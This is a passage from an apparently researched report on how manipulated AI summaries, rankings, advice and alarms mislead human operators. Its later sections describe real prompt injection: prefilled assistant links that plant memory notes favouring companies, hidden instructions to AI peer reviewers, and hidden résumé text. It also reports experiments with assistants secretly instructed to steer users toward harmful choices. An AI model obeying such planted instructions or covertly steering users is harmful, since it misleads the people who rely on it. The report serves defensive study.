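People can also be wrong about what influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown alongside user reviews, participants said they preferred the reviews and would side with them if the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants said it was. Some were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful.

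This is a problem for any study that relies on people's own accounts, including Fan and colleagues' sorting of trials by stated reason. It also casts doubt on warnings designed to make readers more sceptical, because these readers were already sceptical but unaware that the summary had affected them. The study used ordinary AI summaries, with no attacker.

### A favourable summary and the decision to buy

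Choices measure reliance more directly than ratings do. The original version of the study by Alessa and colleagues assumed that a change of tone would sway readers. The version published in 2025 included a test with 70 participants, who read either original product reviews or AI summaries of reviews and said whether they would buy the product. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, they said yes 83.7% of the time after a summary and 52.3% of the time after an original review.

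Willingness to buy rose from 52.3% to 83.7%, a difference of 31.4 percentage points, or 32 when calculated from the rounded figures of 52% and 84%. The relative increase was 60%, so it would be wrong to say that readers became "32% more likely" to buy.

Live Science reports that the summaries in this comparison were positive, so the result is a poor guide to AI summaries in general. In the sample of Amazon reviews that Alessa and colleagues analysed, models often toned praise down. GPT-3.5-turbo turned a positive review into a neutral summary in 7.4% of cases, and a neutral or negative review into a positive summary in only 4.0%. The small model Phi-3-mini toned positive reviews down to neutral in 21.2% of cases and produced a positive summary of a neutral or negative review in 3.8%. Someone who read a random selection of these summaries would sometimes be less keen on a product than the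 original reviewer was. A test of ordinary model error would need a random selection, including the summaries that hurt sales.

Favourable summaries are the right ones to test for studying attacks, though, because a dishonest seller would try to get a positive summary every time. No attacker took part in this experiment, but it gives a rough idea of what a seller could gain. If planted text made half of a product's summaries favourable, and readers of the other half were as willing to buy as readers of the original reviews, willingness to buy would rise by about 16 points.

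Even that figure is probably too high for a real shop. Participants spent no money, and real shoppers can look at prices, photographs, rival products and the reviews themselves. Seventy people are enough to show that a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but too few to estimate its size very precisely.

### Summaries that change what people remember

Unlike shoppers, who usually know a product only from what others have written, a police officer who attended an accident remembers it and could in principle use that memory to correct a bad summary. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, investigated whether people do this or whether the summary changes what they remember.

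Researchers first tested for ordinary model error by asking ChatGPT and Gemini for factual summaries of two 25-second animated films in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes, and that 19 failed to mention the collision. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details the researchers considered central. These rates come from two very similar films, two models and a single prompt, so they don't measure how often AI summaries of real footage fail.

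The second part tested the effect on people. The films were identical except that one showed a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield ("give way") sign. Participants watched one film and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary, which named the correct sign for some and the wrong one for others. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the film, including one about the sign. According to SmarterArticles, 328 of the 331 participants passed the attention checks.

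According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), 83.6% of participants who read an accurate summary chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The participants had evidently watched the film, since 96.6% remembered whether it took place by day or night.

Sim and colleagues made the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text so that it named the wrong sign. They present the work as a study of harm without an attacker, but a single false detail in a fluent, otherwise credible summary is what an attacker would aim for. Forcepoint's altered email produced summaries of this kind. The memory test did not cover the most common error in unedited summaries, leaving out the collision, so the experiment provides no evidence about omissions. It seems unlikely that many people would forget a crash because a summary didn't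 mention it.

### How many people followed the summary

The gap of 38.8 percentage points includes both the harm from the misleading summary and the help from the accurate one, which reminded people of the right sign. The two effects are hard to separate because no group read a summary that left the sign out.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many people followed the summary. It assumes that a share x of people answer with whatever sign the summary named, and the rest ignore it and are right with probability a. Then x + (1 − x)a = 0.836 in the accurate group, and (1 − x)a = 0.448 in the misled group. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x = 0.388, so a is about 0.73. Under these assumptions, about 39% of people followed the summary, and the others were right about 73% of the time.

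The share of misled readers who ended up with an implanted false memory is probably smaller than the more than half reported in TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*. In that group, 55% chose the wrong sign, but so did 16% of those who read an accurate summary, and some misled readers would have made the same mistake anyway. SmarterArticles notes that the misled group's 44.8% accuracy is worse than a coin toss, but it is also consistent with guessing, because the margin of error for about 164 people is nearly 8 points either way.

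A wrong answer also does not prove that the summary replaced the memory. Some people may never have noticed the sign and used the summary to fill the gap. Others may have remembered a stop sign but trusted the summary more, although they were told to answer from their own memory of the film. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking misled participants to choose between the sign in the film and one that appeared in neither the film nor the summary. People who still remembered the original sign would choose correctly.

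An officer who deferred to the AI summary but still remembers the right sign could correct his account if someone showed him the footage or asked him to think again. If the summary has changed his memory, he would sincerely describe the wrong sign in court, and his testimony would appear to confirm the summary that caused his error.

### Labels and reading conditions

Sim and colleagues also varied who participants thought had written the summary. TecnoAndroid reports that 46.3% of misled readers answered correctly when told that an AI system had written it, and 43.4% when told that a human professional had. Neuroscience News concludes that knowing the source gave people no protection, but this again treats the lack of a significant difference as proof of no difference. If the groups were the same size, each had about 82 people, and the 2.9-point difference has a margin of error of about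 15 points. The study could therefore easily have missed a 10-point improvement from labelling the source, but not the improvement of almost 40 points needed to match people who read an accurate summary. General trust in AI and familiarity with it made no clear difference either.

The way participants read the summary may have increased its effect. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* reports that they read it one sentence per page and had to wait at least a second before continuing. People at work often skim, and a reader who never reaches the sentence about the sign can't be misled by the error in it. Careful reading might also help people spot mistakes, but in this experiment many mistakes evidently occurred despite it.

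### A similar experiment with a weaker result

Another experiment found less harm from summaries. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию* describes a study in which 180 people read a short article, did a distracting task and were divided into five groups of 36. One group had no further contact with the material, two read an AI summary of the article, and two discussed the article with a chatbot. In each pair, one group got an honest version of the AI and the other a deliberately misleading one. Everyone then said which points they remembered from the original article.

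The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. The misleading summary produced slightly more than the honest summary, but the difference could have been due to chance. The MIT Media Lab also reports, in an overview of its research on false memories, that chatbots that slipped in misinformation caused significantly more false recollections than misinformation delivered as text. Because the AI systems in these experiments were designed to mislead people, the experiments resemble an attack more closely than a study of accidental error would.

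The weak result for summaries doesn't necessarily contradict Sim and colleagues. With 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its participants could also answer "unsure", according to PsyPost's *conversational ai can increase false memory formation*, whereas those who had seen the film had to choose a sign. An "unsure" option lets someone with a vague memory avoid giving a false answer.

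Timing is another likely reason. The film experiment was modelled on a 1978 study by Loftus, Miller and Burns, who showed people slides of an accident and then misled them about a road sign. According to SmarterArticles, they found that misleading information had more effect just before the memory test than immediately after the event. Sim and colleagues waited a day or two, until the memory had faded, and gave people the summary just before the questions. In the article study, only a short task separated the article from the summary. An officer who reads and signs an AI draft two days after an incident is in the more vulnerable position.

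### Which operators these results describe

An officer checking a report of an incident he attended, or a doctor checking a note of her own consultation, resembles the participants who had seen the film. A SOC analyst, however, never saw the intrusion, so she has no memory of it for a summary to distort, and she can only compare the summary with the logs. She is more like someone who is given a hard exam question together with a confident explanation.

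For this reason, multiplying Pandey and Bhujang's 96% rate of distorted summaries by the 39% of people who followed a false detail would not give a valid estimate of how often attacks would deceive an analyst. The distorted summaries mostly omitted or softened an attack, while the memory experiment tested a substituted fact. The participants also could not rewatch the film, whereas an analyst can open the logs if she has the time and a reason to.

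The effects could be larger or smaller among professionals at work. Fan and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound for more complex settings, because real systems add time pressure and richer displays. But professionals also know more, can often consult the source material and may face consequences for mistakes, which should make them harder to fool. Most participants in the 2026 experiments on explanations and memory were recruited from online platforms and were not doing their own jobs. Lakkaraju and Bastani did test people with relevant expertise, and misled them by hiding the information they needed to apply that expertise.

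## Experiments with people: rankings, recommendations and alarms

Lakkaraju and Bastani misled people by leaving a fact out of an explanation. A ranking can change a decision without leaving anything out, just by changing the order of the items. Most experiments on rankings, recommendations and alarms also measure more than trust, because participants have to vote, choose an applicant or respond to a warning.

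As in the experiments on summaries, the researchers usually planted the skewed ranking, wrong advice or false alarm themselves to simulate the output of a successful attack.

### Reordering search results

The search engine manipulation effect is people's tendency to adopt whichever view the top search results favour. Epstein and Robertson (2015) named the effect in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* and tested it in five experiments with 4,556 people. Epstein (2023) later reprinted the paper in testimony to the US Senate.

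Participants read short biographies of election candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to read real web pages about the candidates on a mock search engine before choosing again. In the first four experiments, Americans chose between the two candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2010, whom they barely knew. All participants could open the same 30 pages, listed six to a screen, but the order varied by group. One group saw pages favouring Julia Gillard first and pages favouring Tony Abbott last, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 election, with undecided voters, three candidates and no control group.

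In some versions, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one opposing page up to third or fourth place.

| Experiment | People | Growth in support for the favoured candidate | Gain as a share of all who saw a biased order | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 22 points | 75% |
| San Diego, opposing page fourth | 102 | 63.3% | 28 points | 85% |
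| San Diego, opposing page third | 102 | 36.7% | 16 points | 100% |
| US online, opposing page third | 2,100 | 37.1% | 19 points | 91% |
| India, real election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 4 points | 99.5% |

Epstein and Robertson report the percentage growth in support, which they call vote manipulation power. Their published vote counts also give the gain in percentage points. In the US online experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people in the two biased groups initially chose the candidate their results would favour, and 961 did so after seeing the results. The increase of 260 people is a 37.1% growth in support, or a gain of 18.6 percentage points across the two groups.

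The control group in that experiment also moved towards Gillard, by about 6 points, so the pages probably made her look slightly better in any order. Subtracting this shift leaves a gain of about 18 points for Gillard when the order favoured her and about 19 for Abbott when it favoured him. These similar gains are good evidence that the order caused the change.

The awareness figures probably understate how many people noticed the bias. The researchers asked participants whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, and counted them as aware only if they said yes and mentioned bias in their comments. This avoided suggesting bias to participants, but it missed anyone who noticed it and wasn't bothered.

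Noticing the bias did not visibly protect people from it. In the online experiment, support for the favoured candidate grew by 45.0% among the 120 people who showed awareness of the bias and by 36.3% among the others. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness may even strengthen the effect, but the confidence interval for those 120 people runs from 32% to 58%, so the two groups may not differ.

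### How much this could change a real vote

Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, accepts that ranking order can influence votes but argues that the headline numbers overstate the effect. The published measure combines gains for rival candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. She is right that this measure differs from the proportion of voters whom the ranking swayed, although Epstein and Robertson describe it that way in their discussion. In the online experiment, that proportion was about half the published figure.

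But their formula for the winning margin still works in an evenly divided race between two candidates. In their example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and biased results raise support for one candidate by 25%. An electorate of 1,000 would then have 80 undecided voters online, 40 on each side. Ten voters switch to the favored candidate, making the split 50 to 30. The margin is 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate, because each switch adds a vote for one candidate and removes one from the other.

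The Indian result is the best guide to a real election, since the voters knew the candidates and had heard the campaign. Zweig calculates that between 2% and 4% of all participants moved to the favoured candidate, depending on the candidate. The often-quoted 20% comes from removing 56 people who reacted against the favoured candidate, which raised the measured growth in support from 10.6% to 19.8%. Removing people because of how they responded is hard to justify, unless the manipulator could identify such people in advance. Another popular figure, 80%, comes from moderate Republicans in the US online experiment, and Zweig objects that anyone who examines enough subgroups will find an extreme one by chance.

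Even in India, participants stated a preference minutes after searching, and nobody checked how they voted. The effect may also be small for people who have already made up their minds. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), a study of search results and AI-generated podcasts, cites earlier findings that people with strong views engage less with opposing ones and rarely change their attitudes. It also cites evidence that skewed results change attitudes in other settings.

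### Replications, and one that failed

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the design on three topics unrelated to elections, with 1,137 US residents who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic they were given. Support for the favoured view grew by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. In the artificial intelligence experiment, the number of supporters rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, a gain of about 13 percentage points. The bias in that experiment was not disguised, and 38.2% of the participants noticed it.

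This replication came from Epstein's own institute and used the same mock search engine, so it is weaker support than an independent team's would be. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) ran a more independent, preregistered test in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They showed search results to people with mild views on five debated topics. The results were balanced overall, but their order had one of three levels of bias. Attitudes changed by about the same amount at every level, so order alone had no detectable effect.

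In a further exploratory analysis, Draws and colleagues found signs that participants moved towards the majority view among the results they had examined. This could reconcile the two sets of experiments. Epstein and Robertson spread 30 pages over five screens, and participants spent most of their time on the first. Order may therefore matter mainly because it determines what people read. An alert queue works in much the same way, because analysts can only be persuaded by the files they open.

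*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, gives a different explanation. Most searches are for simple facts, and the top result is usually right, so people learn to trust it and carry the habit over to questions of opinion. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* similarly argues that following honest rankings is sensible. If people learn the habit this way, an operator whose ranked queue is nearly always right will learn it too.

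### One AI answer in place of a list

Search engines increasingly put a written answer above the results. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, researchers added an answer box to search results biased towards one candidate. Support for that candidate grew by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. People shown the box opened fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25. An attacker who controls the answer may therefore benefit because people read less of the other evidence, even if the answer itself persuades few of them.

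*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries that took one side of a debated issue. Participants' attitudes moved towards the side the summary took, and a summary at the top of the page moved them more than one in the middle. The study tested whether people treat the first thing on the page as an anchor, and the effect of placement fits that idea.

In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), researchers showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults either ordinary search results or answers taken from Google's AI Overviews for nine searches. On average, people trusted the AI answers less than the ordinary results. Links and citations raised their trust in the AI answers, even when the sources were wrong or invented. A record of where information came from can help only if someone checks it, and an attacker can exploit readers who don't by adding plausible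 references. However, the experiment measured how much people trusted the answers, not whether they relied on them.

### Wrong advice to radiologists, recruiters and national security decision-makers

Unlike a list, a recommendation gives people a conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what radiologists do when that conclusion is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

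| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The gap in each row combines the harm from wrong ratings with the help from right ones, as in the memory experiment by Sim and colleagues. An incorrect rating isn't necessarily a missed cancer, since the scale has several categories. Even so, the fall among the most experienced radiologists is striking, because the image on the screen contained everything they needed to disagree. A SOC analyst who reads only a summary has less evidence to check it against.

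In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some participants advice from an AI system. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew AI well.

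An introductory course on AI could therefore move staff from mild distrust to over-reliance. But this is only a possibility, because the experiment compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone through training. The participants were also members of the public rather than military officers, who would know more about aircraft and have more at stake.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), 528 people screened applications of comparable quality for 16 occupations, with advice from simulated AI systems that favoured particular racial groups. People selected the groups at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice was neutral. When the system favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Some people followed the bias even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

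The 90% is the highest rate across conditions, not the average. The applicants were also equally qualified, which made the advice easy to accept because no single choice was a mistake that a careful recruiter could have spotted. The harm appears only when someone counts choices across many vacancies. The experiment is therefore a good model for an attacker who wants to favour one of several qualified applicants, but much weaker evidence about getting an unqualified one hired.

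### Assistants with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 participants discussed either a purchase or a personal problem with an AI assistant and rated their options before and after. Some talked to a neutral assistant, and others to one that the researchers had secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful option. In one version, the researchers also gave the manipulative assistant a set of psychological tactics.

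In the financial scenarios, 35.8% of people moved towards a harmful option after talking to the neutral assistant, compared with 62.3% for the assistant with a hidden aim and 59.6% for the one that also had the tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5% respectively. Adding the tactics made no measurable difference, so a supplier or insider who can edit an assistant's standing instructions may need little knowledge of psychology to steer people.

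The scenarios were invented, and participants had nothing to lose by changing their ratings. They could argue with the assistant, but they didn't know it had its own objective.

### An adversary trained on human choices

The assistants in that study had a fixed instruction. An attacker could instead plan each step using a mathematical model of how people behave. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a task without any manipulation. They then trained an adversary against the network by trial and error, because practising on real people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

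In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might give a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when. Its goal was to make people favor one square, the target. It tended to put rewards on the target when a person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 volunteers chose the target 70% of the time.

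As with the supplier reports in the theory section, the attacker misled people without lying. Every reward appeared exactly as assigned, and only the timing was misleading. The attack depended on a good model of human behaviour. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm got simulated people to choose its preferred square 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on human data.

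Another task is closer to watching for rare alerts. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The rare symbol appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could only choose when the rare symbols appeared, and it never saw how a particular person responded. It spread them through the task but placed more towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 volunteers who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols appeared at random.

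That is a modest increase of 23%, but it came from timing alone, which outsiders can influence in many workplaces.

In a third task, people acted as investors over ten rounds. In each round, they could give up to 20 units of money to a partner, who received triple the amount and decided how much to return. When the adversary played the partner and tried to maximise its own earnings, it returned generous sums at first to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A version of the same software with a different goal made both players' earnings more equal. Dezfouli and colleagues included this version to show that the method doesn't have to harm anyone.

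In these games, the adversary controlled all the relevant feedback and had data on hundreds of earlier players. An intruder who writes a few log entries has neither advantage, but the supplier of a tool that records every click would be better placed to try something similar.

### Making people abandon a good system

*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks meant to make people stop using an AI system that works well. The attacker wants people to notice the system's errors, whereas many other attackers want people to accept a false output. A saboteur could use such an attack to get a SOC to switch off a useful detector.

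In one experiment, 225 people identified birds in photographs with help from a model that was 96% accurate. They gave their own answer, saw the model's and then decided on a final one. The researchers attacked five of the first 16 photographs by adding subtle noise that made the model name the wrong bird. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for the rest chose photographs on which people were likely to be confident, judging by how often earlier participants had agreed with one another.

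The next ten photographs contained no attacks, and the model was right every time. These photographs were harder for people, with only a third to two-thirds of earlier participants agreeing on an answer, so ignoring the model was likely to cause mistakes. Participants agreed with it less often if they had previously seen it fail on birds they were confident about (p = 0.031). An error on an easily recognised bird seems to reduce later agreement more than an error on an unfamiliar one. The size of the error made little difference.

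The choice of photographs had a small effect, explaining about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model. Self-reported trust fell by a margin that could be chance (p = 0.07), and the groups did not clearly differ in how often they switched to the model's answer after initially disagreeing. Every group saw attacks, so the experiment compares two attack timings and doesn't measure how much an attack reduces reliance.

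Lu and colleagues then designed software to choose when to attack. Trust cannot be observed directly, so the software infers it from whether the person accepts the model's recommendations. Suppose the attacker starts by assuming that high and low trust are equally likely, and that people accept 90% of recommendations when trust is high and 40% when it is low. If the person rejects one, the probability of low trust rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. The full method also allows trust to change between tasks, depending on whether there was an attack and how confident people usually are about that photograph.

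The attacker's payoff is

U = w_a × N_accept + w_r × N_reject − c × N_attack,

where the three N terms count accepted recommendations, rejected recommendations and attacks. The weights w_a and w_r say how much the attacker values acceptance and rejection, and c is the cost of an attack, such as the risk of exposure. In the tests, acceptance was worth nothing and rejection 0.5. If an attack costs 0.2, it pays only when it causes more than 0.4 extra rejections on average. The software estimates this over the current task and the next one, and then decides whether to attack or wait.

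When the penalty for each attack was moderate, this method beat four simpler strategies, including attacking every time and attacking only when people were likely to be confident. Attacking every time did about as well when the penalty was very small, and never attacking did about as well when it was very large. But Lu and colleagues tested the timing software only on simulated people, some of whom they modelled on the participants in the bird experiment. The payoff also counts an attack as a success when someone rejects the attacked recommendation, even if they were right to reject it because it was wrong. The attacker's score may therefore rise without any extra bad decisions. A better measure would count only the good advice that people rejected.

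### False alarms and misplaced faith in silence

False alarms can have the same result without anyone modelling the operator. People respond less to warnings after many of them turn out to be false, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested it in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*. Participants worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were real. The rest tended to respond to all of them or none.

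An alarm also influences people when it is silent. Human-factors researchers use "compliance" for responding when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for assuming that all is well when it doesn't. "Reliance" has a broader meaning in the rest of this report, so "reliance on silence" is clearer here. An attacker can reduce compliance by flooding an operator with false alarms, or exploit reliance on silence by suppressing an alert.

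Signal detection theory helps explain why a system can't easily protect both. It describes a detector by how well it separates real events from harmless ones and by the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Suppose a detector gives harmless events an average score of 0 and attacks an average score of 2. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the separation, written d′, is 2. Out of 1,000 events, 20 are attacks. The table shows the average results if the share of alarms the operator responds to matches the share that are real, as it did for most people in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues.

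| Alarm threshold | Alarms | Share that are real | Attacks with an alarm | Attacks the operator responds to | Attacks with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 10% | 17 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 31% | 10 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 71% | 3 | 2.2 | 17 |

The lowest threshold detects the most attacks, but the operator responds to the fewest. Raising it to 2 nearly doubles the number of attacks that get a response, even though seven more pass without an alarm. At 3, the operator believes most alarms, but there are too few of them. An attacker could double the number of alarms at the lowest threshold by triggering false ones. Only 5% would then be real, and the operator would respond to an average of 0.8 attacks instead of 1.6.

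The figures in the table are for an operator who picks alarms at random. An operator who can see what triggered each alarm should do better, unless the attacker has made the false alarms look like real ones.

False alarms may also make people less willing to rely on an aid when it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley asked 32 students to steer a tracking display while an automated aid monitored for system failures. Frequent false alarms made the students less willing to respond to the aid's alarms or rely on its silence. Frequent misses seemed to affect only their reliance on its silence. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did.

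An operator who no longer trusts the aid at all may check the source material and find the intrusion, but checking leaves less time for other work, which can help the attacker. The students faced an unreliable machine rather than a deliberate flood of alarms, so the experiment doesn't settle what an operator would do after realising that someone was causing them.

### Altered images that some radiologists caught

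Attackers can also change the evidence that both the AI system and the operator examine. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, using a generative model to alter the parts of mammograms that matter for diagnosis. The altered images changed an AI system's diagnosis from right to wrong in 69.1% of the cases it had classified correctly. Five breast-imaging radiologists then tried to spot the altered images by eye, and each identified between 29% and 71% of them.

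If the radiologists were as good at spotting the images that fooled the AI system as they were at spotting the rest, between 20% and 49% of attacks would have fooled both. The share might be higher in practice, because these radiologists were looking for tampering, whereas a radiologist on an ordinary shift is looking for cancer and has no particular reason to doubt the image. With only five radiologists, we can't tell whether the wide range reflects training, talent or chance.

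Still, this is one of the more encouraging results for human review. The alterations were visible in the image, so the radiologists could use what they knew about how breast tissue looks.

### What moves experts and novices

Experience in the subject usually reduces the harm from wrong output but doesn't remove it. When the AI rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Among the Americans who judged Australian candidates online, biased results raised support for the favoured candidate by 38.7% if people knew little about the candidates, and by 19.3% if they reported knowing more. In India, the figures were 13.7% and 10.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

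Knowledge of AI protects people less reliably. In the aircraft task, a little knowledge of AI was associated with more over-reliance. Strong trust in AI may also be a risk, since Fan and colleagues count participants with such trust among the most vulnerable in their explanation experiment.

Confidence may explain some of these differences. In their earlier position paper, Fan and colleagues cite research in which self-confident people deferred less to AI and people with tight deadlines deferred more. An expert with no time may therefore behave much like a novice. Studies disagree on whether people trust AI more on simple tasks or complex ones.

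Confidence could also make experts easier targets for sabotage. In the bird experiment, errors reduced reliance most when people felt sure of the answer, and experts feel sure more often. An expert might resist a false recommendation but, after a few obvious errors, stop using a system that would have caught her own mistakes. None of these experiments exposed the same professionals to both kinds of attack, so we don't know how large the risk from sabotage is.

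## Manipulation found in deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers created the manipulation themselves. Companies, job applicants, authors and a litigant have also tried to influence AI systems in ordinary use, and investigators have counted some of these attempts. Some of the best-known counts don't include how many items the investigators searched, so they don't show how common the practice is.

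### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

In February 2026, Microsoft reported a form of memory poisoning that it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Many websites have a button that opens an AI assistant and asks it to summarise the page. Microsoft's security researchers found companies also using these buttons to add themselves to the assistant's memory.

The attack uses a button whose link contains a ready-written request. When a reader clicks it, their assistant opens with the request already entered. The request is for a summary, but it includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves a note alongside the other things it remembers about the user, such as their preferred writing style. The reader gets the summary they wanted and has little reason to look further. When they ask for advice on suppliers weeks later, the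 assistant consults the note and may favour the company. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief who has forgotten the click commits millions to a cloud provider.

Telling a model to distrust instructions in outside text probably doesn't help here, because the instruction arrives as part of the user's own request. The saved note then looks like something the user wanted the assistant to know.

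Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found over 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft lists the link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok and says companies targeted every major AI platform, but doesn't break the count down by assistant. Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group. Several offered health or financial advice, and one sold security products. Free tools can add such buttons to a website, which may explain why companies in unrelated industries used similar requests.

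Microsoft doesn't say how many emails or links it examined, or how many people clicked, so the number of people each request reached is unknown. A count based on email also misses buttons people came across while browsing.

The count also does not show how often the manipulation worked. Suppose 1,000 people receive a link, 2% click it, half of their assistants save the note, and a tenth of those users later ask a relevant question. Only one person would get an answer that the note could influence, and that person might still choose another company. Microsoft used a fictional website to show how an assistant saves such a note, but did not report testing how much the note changed later recommendations. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. An independent test would be more convincing,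 because Microsoft makes Copilot.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, by Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in South Korea, reports a separate search that found 18 such papers, one more than Nikkei had found. The instructions in ten papers were only to write a positive review, in three only to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three papers supplied an outline of the review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial faults to mention.

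Lin searched the web for phrases he expected the instructions to contain, so he would have missed any that were worded differently. He would also have missed any text that authors hid in a conference submission and removed before posting the paper publicly. The same searches on four other preprint sites found nothing. Lin calls his count a lower bound, not an estimate of how common the practice is.

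Some authors defended their hidden text as a trap, or honeypot. Lin replies that a real trap would be neutral or would obviously spoil the review, for example by telling the AI system to review a different paper, whereas all 18 instructions favoured the author.

The defence also depends on reviewers being forbidden to use AI. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% explicitly prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Policies in computer science may differ, but wherever some AI help is allowed, a hidden instruction could mislead a reviewer who has broken no rule.

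Seven of the papers contained identical instructions, so some authors may have copied the text without much thought. For this reason, in the published version of his article, Lin classifies the practice as a questionable research practice, which is less serious than fabrication or plagiarism. He allows for a harsher judgement where an author demonstrably deceived an editor.

Lin doesn't report what reviews the 18 papers received. In his small test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Wanjura and colleagues also found little effect on most newer models in a larger grading experiment. A reviewer who just asks a chatbot for its opinion may be more exposed to this manipulation.

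### Hidden text in résumés

The count for résumés is more informative because the researchers searched a collection of known size. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 came from its applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The rest came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to 2019. The researchers' software flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total.

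The software first looked for text that people can't see, such as tiny type or white letters on a white page. A language model then classified each passage as attempted manipulation or a harmless leftover from the page design. The researchers checked the results on 62,029 of the résumés with a slower method, which used a model to compare a picture of each page with the text that software extracted from it. They then inspected samples by hand.

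| Which method flagged the résumé | Résumés | Inspected by hand | Contained deliberately hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main method only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Slower method only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe 1% as a lower bound, but the table suggests the true share could be lower or higher. About 14% of the main method's flags were wrong, and removing those would lower the figure to about 0.9%. A sample of 100 unflagged résumés contained no hidden text, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. That would mean some 1,800 missed cases, compared with roughly 720 that the two methods found, so the true share in this group could be as high as 4%.

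Of the 1% of résumés that were flagged, more than 90% contained no hidden instructions. They mostly had hidden lists of skills, and some had invented experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement. Based on the published percentages, only about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained an instruction.

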